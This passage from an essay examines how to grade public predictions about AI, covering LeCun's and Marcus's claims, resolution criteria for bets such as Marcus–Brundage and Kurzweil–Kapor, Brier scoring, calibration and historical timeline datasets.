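The claim about text is harder to test because its wording changes. At Davos LeCun ruled out reaching human-level AI "by just training on text". In May 2025, in an interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he ruled out reaching it "by just scaling up LLMs". In January 2026 Fortune reported him as saying that language models will never achieve humanlike intelligence, without the word "just". A large language model could reach human level without contradicting the first version if it also learned from video, or without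 contradicting the second if it were redesigned. Either result would contradict the third. Fortune was paraphrasing, so the reporter, rather than LeCun, may have dropped the qualification.

### Extinction, predicted and denied

For more than three years, LeCun has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him calling an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". Asked in 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to pose a threat, he said "that's complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. In October 2026 he told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. No particular date would confirm his view, and if extinction proved him wrong, nobody would be left to correct the record.

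A prediction that AI will cause human extinction by a given date can be proved wrong, but nobody would be alive to record it as right. For example, anyone alive on 1 January 2031 could mark "AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030" as wrong. Scorecards can therefore only list dated predictions of extinction as wrong or pending, and dated denials as right or pending. This would be true whether the danger had been tiny or humanity had been very lucky, so comparing the two camps' hit rates shows almost nothing about which of them understood the risk.

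Human survival is weak evidence of who was right, even when someone gives a number. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. If we simplify his estimate to 10% and read LeCun's "zero concerns" as a probability of zero, ten years of survival are certain on LeCun's view and 90% likely on Hubinger's. An observer who initially considered the two views equally likely should end the decade favouring LeCun's by about 53% to 47%.

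The reasons people give for their views on extinction are often easier to test than the views themselves. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports LeCun's explanation that recent incidents with rogue AI agents came from leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run such agents, and investigators can check this. At Davos, LeCun called language models "intrinsically unsafe", because nobody can control them directly, but not particularly dangerous, because "they're not particularly smart either". If models became much smarter and stayed as hard to control, this argument would become a reason for concern. He also predicted successors with safety rules that users could not get around by changing the prompt. Once somebody builds such a system, a single user who gets around the rules this way will refute the prediction.

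LeCun does see dangers in AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else", so it would be wrong to record his position as "no risk".

Inhumain's scorecard labels claims that are "too vague to evaluate" as unfalsifiable and leaves them unscored. The rule is sensible, but Inhumain applies it unevenly. It gives this label to the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which the Center for AI Safety organised and hundreds of researchers signed, because the statement has no timeline or mechanism. The scorecard also includes a claim of "likely doom" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. That claim has no timeline either, and Inhumain describes it as unfalsifiable in the notes but lists its status as "pending". Geoffrey Hinton's warning of "an existential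 threat within decades" is also pending, with a deadline of about 2043 that Inhumain seems to have supplied. But people can face a threat for twenty years without being harmed, so reaching 2043 would not show that Hinton was wrong.

Another reason the 2023 statement is in the wrong place is that it is a recommendation to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A recommendation should go in the record as a stance whether or not it has a timeline.

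The scorecard's table of risk predictions contains only warnings, with no denials of extinction, and LeCun appears elsewhere on the page only for his views on AGI. By Inhumain's own definition, his dismissal of extinction risk as "preposterously ridiculous" is unfalsifiable, like the 2023 statement. When someone predicts that a thing won't happen and it does, Inhumain writes, "we do not penalize them for cautious underestimates" unless they were clearly wrong about the direction. Optimists whose AGI is late get no matching allowance. Their predictions are still marked "wrong", with at most a note if progress was substantial.

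### Extracting a testable claim

Armstrong and Sotala didn't want to discard every philosophical argument about AI, so they proposed extracting something testable from each. Some predictions can be graded as written, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. But when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicts an "Omega point" in 2040, a reader has to study the paper to find out what would count as one and, more importantly, what wouldn't.

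One way to get a testable claim from a purely philosophical argument is to ask what someone who believed it would expect to see. For example, one AI project might use advanced algorithms and another might use modified human brains. Someone who accepts the Chinese Room argument thinks the first can never be conscious. It is easier to seem conscious if you are conscious, so they should expect the second project to be more likely to produce something that seems conscious. People could in principle test this prediction because it is about behaviour.

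Searle need not accept this prediction. His thought experiment begins with a set of rules that imitates a Chinese speaker perfectly, so he had no need to doubt that a program could seem conscious. If the algorithms came first, his argument would be unaffected. Armstrong and Sotala expect this kind of objection and say it is not necessarily fatal, because the intuitions that make people believe the argument also support the prediction. That is a fair defence of using the prediction to think about the Chinese Room, but it doesn't justify counting the result in Searle's track record.

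The same method can also be too lenient on a speaker. The philosopher J.R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because of Gödel's theorem. For any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, one can write a true sentence that the system cannot prove, which amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". Lucas thought that people could see the truth of such sentences and machines could not. Armstrong and Sotala replace his conclusion with the claim that self-reference will cause trouble in advanced AI and programmers will have to deal with it. They recommend this version as useful and more likely to be true. It is also far weaker, since programmers could deal with the trouble and then build the machine that Lucas said was impossible.

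Sometimes extraction shows that an alarming claim rules out very little. The researcher Bruce Edmonds argued in 2008 that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. As Armstrong and Sotala point out, this doesn't rule out an algorithm that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it doesn't prove that general AI cannot exist, although it sounds as if it does.

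They warn against using extraction to weaken a favourite argument or to stretch a disliked one, and LeCun's "dead end" could be distorted in either way. An opponent could turn it into "language models will stop improving", which is easy to refute and is not what he said. An admirer could turn it into "language models will need some extra parts", which hardly anyone disputes. A fairer version is that no system with a language model at its core will reach human level. That claim could be refuted but never confirmed. Inhumain's notes suggest that the success of some other approach would settle the question in LeCun's favour, but a language model might still reach human level later.

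Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, summarised Gary Marcus as saying that the failures of OpenAI's language models "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that Alexander was putting the word in his mouth. The Astral Codex Ten post now says that the failures "provide evidence". Alexander's original wording made Marcus much easier to refute, because one later success can undo a proof but only weaken evidence. A claim extracted from a speaker's statement should be recorded beside the speaker's own words, attributed to whoever extracted it, and left out of the speaker's track record unless the speaker accepts it.

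### Marcus's lists of failures

The argument between Marcus and Alexander began with lists of things that language models got wrong. In January 2020 Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, about an early OpenAI model that continues whatever text a user types. When the text described someone who grew up in Athens, GPT-2 correctly continued that they spoke fluent Greek. For Mykonos it produced Creole, and it was right about only one of five lesser-known places. When the text described two trophies on a table and then added another, it gave a total of five. Marcus concluded that GPT-2 tested the idea that a machine can learn everything from data, and that "so far it has failed".

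After OpenAI released GPT-3 later that year, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a new list of stories for it to continue. GPT-3 added "You are now dead" to a story in which someone pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

In 2022, Alexander tried a sample of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, he counted as fixed five to seven of the nine GPT-2 failures, depending on how strict the reader is, and four and a half of the six GPT-3 failures. The following year, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly.

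GPT-2 did fail as Marcus said, but these results undermine the suggestion that such failures showed the limits of the method, because bigger models of similar design stopped failing in those ways.

The size of the improvement in 2022 is less certain. Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only the questions the old version got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed any that the new version had started to get wrong. Even a model that hasn't improved can appear to do better on such a test. If it answers each question correctly half the time at random, it will get about half of its earlier failures right on a second attempt. When Davis ran the full set of GPT-3 questions, he found a much smaller improvement, and some answers had become worse. The original list was also skewed, because Marcus and Davis had designed their questions to be difficult and had discarded those that a game running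 on GPT-3 answered sensibly. Their list could therefore show that GPT-3 made silly mistakes, but not how often it made them.

Another worry is that GPT-4's training data included the questions, which were all over the internet. Alexander had guarded against this by trying a similar example alongside each prompt. One commenter on the GPT-4 results reworded a couple of the prompts and found that the model did just as well. This is reassuring, but the sample is very small.

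In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied to Alexander that some of the examples had been fixed but the general problems had not. He listed the problems as biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, tracking objects and people, and non sequiturs. He thought they all came from a lack of "cognitive models of the world". He offered to bet that, with a day's unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would still find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

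Alexander claimed that later models would fix every failure, and Marcus claimed that people would find new failures in every model. Both claims can be true, so neither fixes nor new failures could settle the exchange. They disagreed about whether the new failures would eventually run out, and Alexander complained that Marcus could not name any kind of reasoning problem that models like GPT would never solve.

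Marcus said he would change his mind if language models on their own ever stopped being weak at understanding the physical and psychological world. In that case, he wrote, "I can retire." But he didn't say how to measure that weakness. In *The new sport of misrepresenting* he argues that a system can do well on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. This is often true, for instance when the answers have leaked into the training data. But if only failures count as evidence of whether a model understands, no performance could show that he is wrong.

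A definition of "world model" would help. Brown University (2026) quotes LeCun describing one as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that follows. Testers could give a language model unfamiliar situations and actions and count its correct predictions. Marcus might say this doesn't test what he means, but he would then have to propose another test. In the later *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he writes that he stands by the objection about world models "100% even today", so it should stay in the record as a current view, separate from the fifteen prompts.

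Alexander ended his side of the exchange by giving a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning. As a test, he suggested checking whether the model could outperform a ten-year-old child. He gave a 97% chance that a model would appear before 2030 that was significantly better "by Gary Marcus' admission", which makes Marcus, his main critic, the judge.

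Alexander also gave a 90% chance that the first widely accepted AGI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, and a 66% chance that it would do so without the hand-built symbolic systems that Marcus, his opponent, recommends. Neither forecast has a deadline, but comparing them implies a 24% chance that this AGI will come from deep learning combined with such systems. Alexander therefore gave Marcus's approach a fair chance of playing a part.

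### Keeping a record of stances

Fact-checkers' habit of not checking predictions works for a newsroom, which can return to a forecast after its deadline. A record of AI researchers' statements would have a large gap if it followed the same practice, because the researchers' influence comes partly from views that will never have a deadline.

An untestable claim should be recorded as a stance, with its exact words and date, and left ungraded. Marking it right because nothing has refuted it would reward people for being vague, and marking it wrong would punish them for a forecast they didn't make. Listing it as "pending" would wrongly imply that a verdict is coming. If the speaker later adds a deadline, the new version becomes a separate entry that a grader can score.

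Each restatement needs its own date, because people change their positions. Marcus says that in 2019 LeCun dismissed GPT-2's failures as a quirk of numbers in a system that nobody had trained to do arithmetic. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, LeCun himself drew attention to its dangerous answers to medical questions. By January 2025 he was saying that language models could not understand the physical world, which is close to what Marcus had been telling him five years earlier.

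## Setting the terms of a prediction and scoring it

A forecast needs more than a deadline to be gradable, because two graders can still disagree about whether the event happened. Resolution criteria can prevent this if, before anyone knows the outcome, the people involved agree on what the grader will look at and how to decide.

### Resolution criteria step by step

Good criteria specify an event, a threshold, a deadline, the deciding evidence, a judge and a rule for unclear cases. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which five people negotiated on X over two days that August, has all six. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that American economic growth would become explosive within a few years, while the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person bet against it.

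The bet is on whether US real GDP per person, which is the country's inflation-adjusted output divided by its population, will rise by at least 15% within a year. The deadline is the last quarter of 2033. The parties will use one named series of figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a government statistics agency. Normally the bet settles without a judgment, as soon as the bureau publishes a qualifying figure. If the bureau abandons the series or the parties dispute the result, a neutral arbiter will decide, though they have yet to choose one. If growth falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will use the bureau's third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions won't reopen the bet.

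The negotiation also closed two loopholes. If a recession cuts output per person from 100 to 85 and it returns to 100 a year later, that is growth of almost 18% in a year, although nobody is richer than before the recession. Moll would have lost money on such a rebound, so he posted a clause that measures growth from the previous peak. MacAskill posted a clause that counts only human beings in the population. Without it, he could have lost the bet during a boom if a statistical office started counting AI systems as people and output per person collapsed as a result.

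The terms still differ from the title in that they don't require the growth to come from AI, so MacAskill's side would also win if something else caused it. The parties probably thought that nothing else could produce 15% growth in a year, and deciding the cause would have required a judge.

A prediction can be hard to score if it names its evidence loosely, even when the rest is precise. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 AI agents will be able to complete, at least half the time, software tasks that take people eight hours or more. The evidence is to be METR's evaluation "and/or other publicly available evaluations", so if METR and another evaluator disagreed, a grader wouldn't know whose figure to use.

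### The clairvoyant test

Decision analysts check whether a question is clear by imagining that they give it to a clairvoyant who knows every future event and measurement but has no opinions. The question is clear if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what they meant. The growth bet passes this test because the clairvoyant only has to look up a number, but "AGI 2027" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as AGI.

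A question can also fail the test because of an ordinary verb. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger. These might be months apart. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, which credits the test to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, gives the example of whether an AI will exhibit a goal that humans did not supply. A clairvoyant could describe everything the AI did and still not know whether to call any of it a goal.

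Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* distinguishes ambiguous questions from misaligned ones, whose terms may be clear but don't match what the writer wanted to know. In *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, two researchers who expected slow progress offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur by January 2026. One milestone was a model scoring above 80% on every task in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and another was a score above 90% on a mathematics benchmark. Anyone can look up such scores, but models might pass the exams decades before human-level AI arrives, so the two researchers could lose the bet and still be right about timelines.

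Words such as "might" and "near future" fail because the clairvoyant can't tell how likely or how soon the speaker means. In 1964 Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, divided his colleagues into "poets", who preferred to express likelihood in words, and "mathematicians", who preferred odds. Most AI researchers use words when they speak publicly. Marcus sorted his predictions for 2025 into high, medium and low confidence but gave no number for any of these levels. One medium-confidence prediction was that 2025 "could well be" the year valuations of major AI companies start to fall. A reader might take that to mean 40% or 70%.

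I.J. Good's "more probable than not" is much more precise than "near future", because it commits him to a probability above 50%. "Near future" sets no minimum or maximum number of years. The head of a start-up may mean next year, and a historian may mean this century. If the speaker is dead or doesn't answer questions, someone else has to supply the numbers.

### Turning a loose statement into a year

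Armstrong and Sotala gave each of 95 statements a single "median" date for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong sets out the rules in *AI timeline prediction data*. If the speaker gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down. If the speaker gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If the speaker predicted only a partial or a superintelligent AI, he used that date without adjusting it. Every year he entered was either one the speaker had predicted or the midpoint of a range.

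Under these rules, the "three to eight years" that *Life* attributed to Minsky in 1970 means 1973 to 1978, and the single date is 1975. Simon's "within twenty years", written in 1960, is harder to date. It could mean a range from 1960 to 1980, with a midpoint of 1970, or an end date of 1980. Armstrong read extracts from the sources and made a judgement in such cases. He also published a copy of the data without his own dates and encouraged others to decide on their rules first and then make their own estimates.

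AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a revised version of the same collection. The group removed duplicates, survey results and some statements that weren't about general AI, and added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. It then replaced the single date with two. The "minimum probable year" (minPY) is the earliest year by which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. The "maximum improbable year" (maxIY) is the latest year by which the statement implies that it is still less likely than not. A statement can have one of these dates without the other.

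| Statement | Single "median" date | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| "I disagree that we will have it in 2050" | None that fits | None | 2050 |

Someone who says human-level AI will arrive in "about 2045" presumably thinks the chance of it passes 50% around then. On that reading, AI is improbable before 2045 and probable afterwards, so both of AI Impacts' dates are 2045. Armstrong's rules give the same year.

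Someone who disagrees that we will have human-level AI in 2050 has said only that it is unlikely by then, so the statement has a maxIY of 2050. It has no minPY, because the speaker may expect human-level AI in 2060, in 2300 or never. Armstrong's rules don't handle this case well, since the only year in the statement is the one the speaker rejects. Entering 2050 would wrongly record a sceptic as expecting AI that year, while leaving the statement out would make the remaining predictions look more optimistic.

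Two dates can also mislead. If someone says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, the minPY is 3000, although the speaker probably expects it much sooner. Similarly, if someone who expects AI in 2020 is asked whether it will exist in 2060, they will say yes, and the minPY will be 2060. The speaker's real halfway date could therefore be earlier than the minPY, but not later. AI Impacts points out a problem with the single date too. "In about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can be recorded 50 years apart, though the speakers may mean nearly the same thing.

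The choice of method changes the overall result by several years. In AI Impacts' version of the data, the median is 2030 for the single dates, 2033 for maxIY and 2037 for minPY. That difference is modest for predictions that span centuries, but even half a year matters for short forecasts. When Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project compiled a history of the team's forecasts, he entered Daniel Kokotajlo's "2030" as 2030.5, the middle of the year, because there was no record of which part of the year Kokotajlo meant.

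### Bets on chess and the Turing test

In a bet, somebody who disagrees with the forecaster has to accept the wording. The odds can also show a limit on each side's probability, though not the probability itself. A person who risks *a* to win *b* breaks even on average if the chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*). In the growth bet, MacAskill's side risks $1 for every $4 it could win, so it breaks even at 20%. If everyone is betting to make money, his side thinks explosive growth is at least 20% likely and Moll's side thinks it is at most 20% likely. But people also bet for attention or to make a point, so these limits may not hold.

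One of the earliest bets about AI began at a cocktail party in August 1968, when John McCarthy lost a friendly game of chess to David Levy, the Scottish champion, during an AI conference in Edinburgh. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) reports that McCarthy then said a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that none would. McCarthy took half of the bet and their host, Donald Michie, took the other half. Levy was earning £895 a year at the time, according to *The History of Computer Chess* (Ginger_GM).

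In late August 1978 Levy won the bet by beating a program called Chess 4.7 in a six-game match in Toronto. He drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth after trying a risky opening, and won the fifth. The program's team conceded the last game.

However, a program had beaten Levy in the fourth game. Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* describes the wager as a bet that no chess computer would beat him within ten years, and read literally, that wording could have cost him £500. The parties evidently took "beat" to mean winning a match, and they were on good enough terms to settle it that way, but strangers might have disputed it. Levy stayed unbeaten in matches until Deep Thought defeated him in 1989. McCarthy's forecast was wrong, but the event he described happened about eleven years after his deadline.

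In *Bet 1*, Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor staked $20,000 on whether a computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). Kapor is betting that none will have. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if he wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the bet. Each bettor or his representative sits on a committee of three, and these two choose the third member. The committee picks three judges and three human contestants, who compete with one computer. Each judge chats by text with each of the four for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The judges then decide whether the computer is human and rank the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median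 rank has to equal or exceed that of at least two of the human contestants. The ranking guards against a lazy judge who calls everyone human, because that judge still has to put the four in order.

Kurzweil and Kapor also protected the terms against changes in language over 27 years. A "human" is a person as people understood the word in 2001, without machine enhancement, and the chat must resemble the instant messaging of that year. The rules can change only if they prove inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to what Turing intended. The general rules require at least three rounds of interviews in a test session, but they leave the committee to decide how many the computer must pass.

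The rules have already been useful. After a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a different version of the Turing test, Kurzweil didn't claim to have won. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he thought the chatbot fell short and expected a long period of dubious claims. The bet was still open in December 2026. In September 2025, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

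### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, taken from two earlier bets that Marcus had proposed. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

| Task | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new mainstream film | Know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and explain the characters, their motives and the plot twist, without reading reviews |
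| 2. Read a new mainstream novel | Reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text, without reading reviews |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries | Engaging, free of obvious inventions, and up to the length and quality of *New York Times* obituaries |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game | Master the basics within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in the game's world |
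| 5. Write legal briefs | Cogent and persuasive, with no invented cases |
| 6. Write a program of more than 10,000 lines | Reliably bug-free, from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert, and not by joining up existing libraries |
| 7. Write books, both fiction and non-fiction | Pulitzer calibre, with little or no human involvement |
| 8. Write screenplays | Oscar calibre, with little or no human involvement |
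| 9. Make scientific discoveries | Paradigm-shifting and of Nobel calibre, with little or no human involvement |
| 10. Put mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Start from proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and succeed on twenty papers out of twenty |

Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need expert ability, and four are at the limits of what the most proficient humans can do. To win, Brundage needs AI to do at least two of the hardest four, even if it does the other six. One reader commented that tasks seven to nine go beyond AGI and that the terms probably favored Marcus. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

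Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. Both will give their stakes to charity whatever happens, so the result determines only who chooses the charities. Brundage risks losing control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000, which makes sense only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning. Marcus only has to think that Brundage's chance is below 91%, so readers can't infer much about Marcus's confidence, and the two men added a note telling readers not to infer it from the odds. In early January 2025, other forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

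A task counts if a system could do it with about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried because there is no money in it. This rule is fair to Brundage, but it means the judges may have to estimate what an untried system would do. They may allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems.

A clairvoyant couldn't say whether a screenplay is of Oscar calibre without forming an opinion. Marcus and Brundage's bet leaves that decision to a panel of mutually agreed judges, who have broad discretion and can take months if they need to. A clairvoyant could foresee the panel's vote, but the terms name no judges, so a forecaster has to guess who will serve as well as how good the screenplays will be.

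Marcus and Brundage's mathematics task originally asked for "arbitrary" proofs, but a single obscure paper can depend on hundreds of results that nobody has put into computer-checkable form. After publication, the mathematician Daniel Litt objected, and he and Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, worked out a narrower version. It covers proofs that rely on results already in computer-checkable libraries, or on results the program can reach by reading a limited number of extra pages, with the limit left "TBA".

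In December 2026 the bet was still open, with a little over a year to run. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote on 2 September that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Marcus is a party to the bet, and his count depends largely on the meaning of words such as "reliably". A count of zero is easier to defend if "reliably" means never failing than if it means failing no more often than a competent person does.

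The count also came before OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results in October. Marcus (2026) acknowledged in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system behind them could be either a real step towards AGI or a clever use of the proof-checking program Lean with no wider ability. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so for task nine the judges will have to decide whether a mathematical theorem can be a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery.

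Litt made his own bet on AI in March 2025, staking $750 against $250 from the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* first describes the event they bet on as an AI writing a paper good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by 2030. Litt then describes it in an interview as an AI working on its own and producing number theory papers that he judged to be as good as those *Annals* published in 2025. The second version is narrower and makes Litt, one of the bettors, the judge.

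Litt conceded in August 2026, more than three years early, even though the arrangement could have tempted him to keep finding faults. He said the event "still has not happened" but that he expected it very soon. His concession is strong evidence that he changed his mind, but a grader who goes by the terms should record the date of the concession and leave the event pending. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes the trouble its author had with a similar prediction, that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The author decided in the summer that the prediction had failed, and then found the matter more ambiguous than expected.

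### The Brier score

Once a grader has decided what happened, forecasts that came with probabilities can receive a score. The usual measure is named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For *N* forecasts,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability of each event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means the forecaster was certain and wrong every time. Some publications also add the error on the opposite outcome, which doubles every score, so readers should check which version they are looking at.

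If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the gap between forecast and outcome is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and squaring it gives a score of 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the gap is 0.8 and the score is 0.64. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by doing that.

*2025 in AI predictions* records Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward. No o-series model solved one that year, so the forecast scores 0.36. A 5% forecast would have scored 0.0025.

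The score rewards people for stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*. The score will be (1 − *p*)² with probability *q*, and *p*² otherwise, so the forecaster should expect

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster says. The first term reaches its minimum, zero, when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% and says so can expect a score of 0.16. Claiming certainty raises the expected score to 0.20, and so does hedging by saying 60%.

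Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome is essential because the unsquared gap would encourage exaggeration, which is already common in public debate about AI. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely would expect an unsquared score of 0.32 by saying 80% but only 0.20 by claiming certainty.

The most common kind of timeline gives a median date, which is a 50% forecast and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens by then. Shane Legg's 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, for example, will score 0.25 either way. To learn more from a timeline, a grader needs the speaker's probabilities for several years. Researchers can also score a whole group's forecasts, as they have with those from the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers.

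### What hit rates hide

Most scorecards use the hit rate, the share of decided predictions that came true, because speakers rarely give probabilities. This measure ignores confidence. Two people who each get eight of ten predictions right have the same hit rate, even if one said 80% each time and the other said 99%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.16 and 0.196. The second is higher because each confident mistake adds almost a full point to the total before averaging. Graders can also raise a hit rate by giving half credit for predictions that were partly right.

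A hit rate also doesn't show how hard the predictions were. Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, which is 94%. His original list included a prediction that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue throughout the year, and a riskier one that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reported a hit rate of 20% in September 2026, but it is meant to log "the loudest public predictions about AI". Cautious predictions come true more often than loud ones, so the gap between 94% and 20% is weak evidence of who understands AI better.

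Anyone can get a Brier score close to zero, the best possible score, by giving 99% to things that are almost certain. Scores can therefore be compared fairly only between forecasters who answered the same questions, which makes surveys and forecasting contests easier to score than interviews.

### Why a few predictions cannot show calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Someone can be well calibrated without knowing much. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

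Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. The Ledger's 20% comes from one success in five settled predictions by different people. A sixth prediction that succeeded would have raised it to 33%. A perfectly calibrated person who makes five independent forecasts at 80% has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of getting all five right, which could make them look too cautious. They also have about a 26% chance of getting three or fewer right, which could make them look overconfident.

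Suppose an overconfident person makes five forecasts at 80% but is right only 60% of the time. That person still has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four right. Even after a hundred forecasts at 80%, a perfectly calibrated person could easily have anywhere from 72 to 88 successes. Few AI researchers have made a hundred public forecasts of any kind, let alone a hundred with the same probability.

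These calculations also assume that the forecasts are independent, but forecasts about AI rarely are. Marcus's list for 2025 has separate entries for unreliability, hallucinations, reasoning errors and unreliable agents. A breakthrough in reliability would probably have made all four wrong, so getting all four right is closer to one success than to four. The AI Futures Project's two forecasts for the end of 2027 are also linked, because if AI can't replace the best human researchers by then, it almost certainly won't beat top experts at virtually everything.

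## How accurate expert forecasts have been as a group

Few AI researchers have made enough dated forecasts to be judged individually, so most evidence about expert accuracy comes from groups. Some of it comes from collections of statements that people chose to make in public. Some comes from surveys and tournaments in which everyone answers the same questions, which makes the answers easier to score.

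### Collections of public statements

The 95 timelines that Armstrong and Sotala compared come from a database of 257 predictions about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to find these predictions by searching the literature from the 1950s onwards. Of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 to experts.

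Armstrong and Sotala used the database to test an old joke that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away, which is near enough to be exciting but far enough off that the forecaster's career may be over before anyone can check. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years after the speaker made them. Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence that experts prefer that distance, which seems right. Their rules may have added to the cluster, because they took the midpoint of a range, so "within forty years" could become twenty. They also reported much the same pattern among non-experts and concluded that expertise added nothing, a finding that no longer stands.

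Another popular idea, the Maes–Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it could still save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the speaker would live for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) were within five years of the speaker's expected death. AI Impacts checked whether older people predict shorter waits and found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

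Fifteen of the predicted dates had already passed when Armstrong and Sotala wrote. The time between prediction and predicted date looked much the same in these failed predictions as in the whole database, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts objects in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that this comparison has a selection effect. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By 2011, all three ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Failed predictions therefore have shorter waits than average, even if people's habits never change. If their waits look like those in the whole database, later forecasters must have been predicting shorter waits than earlier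 ones.

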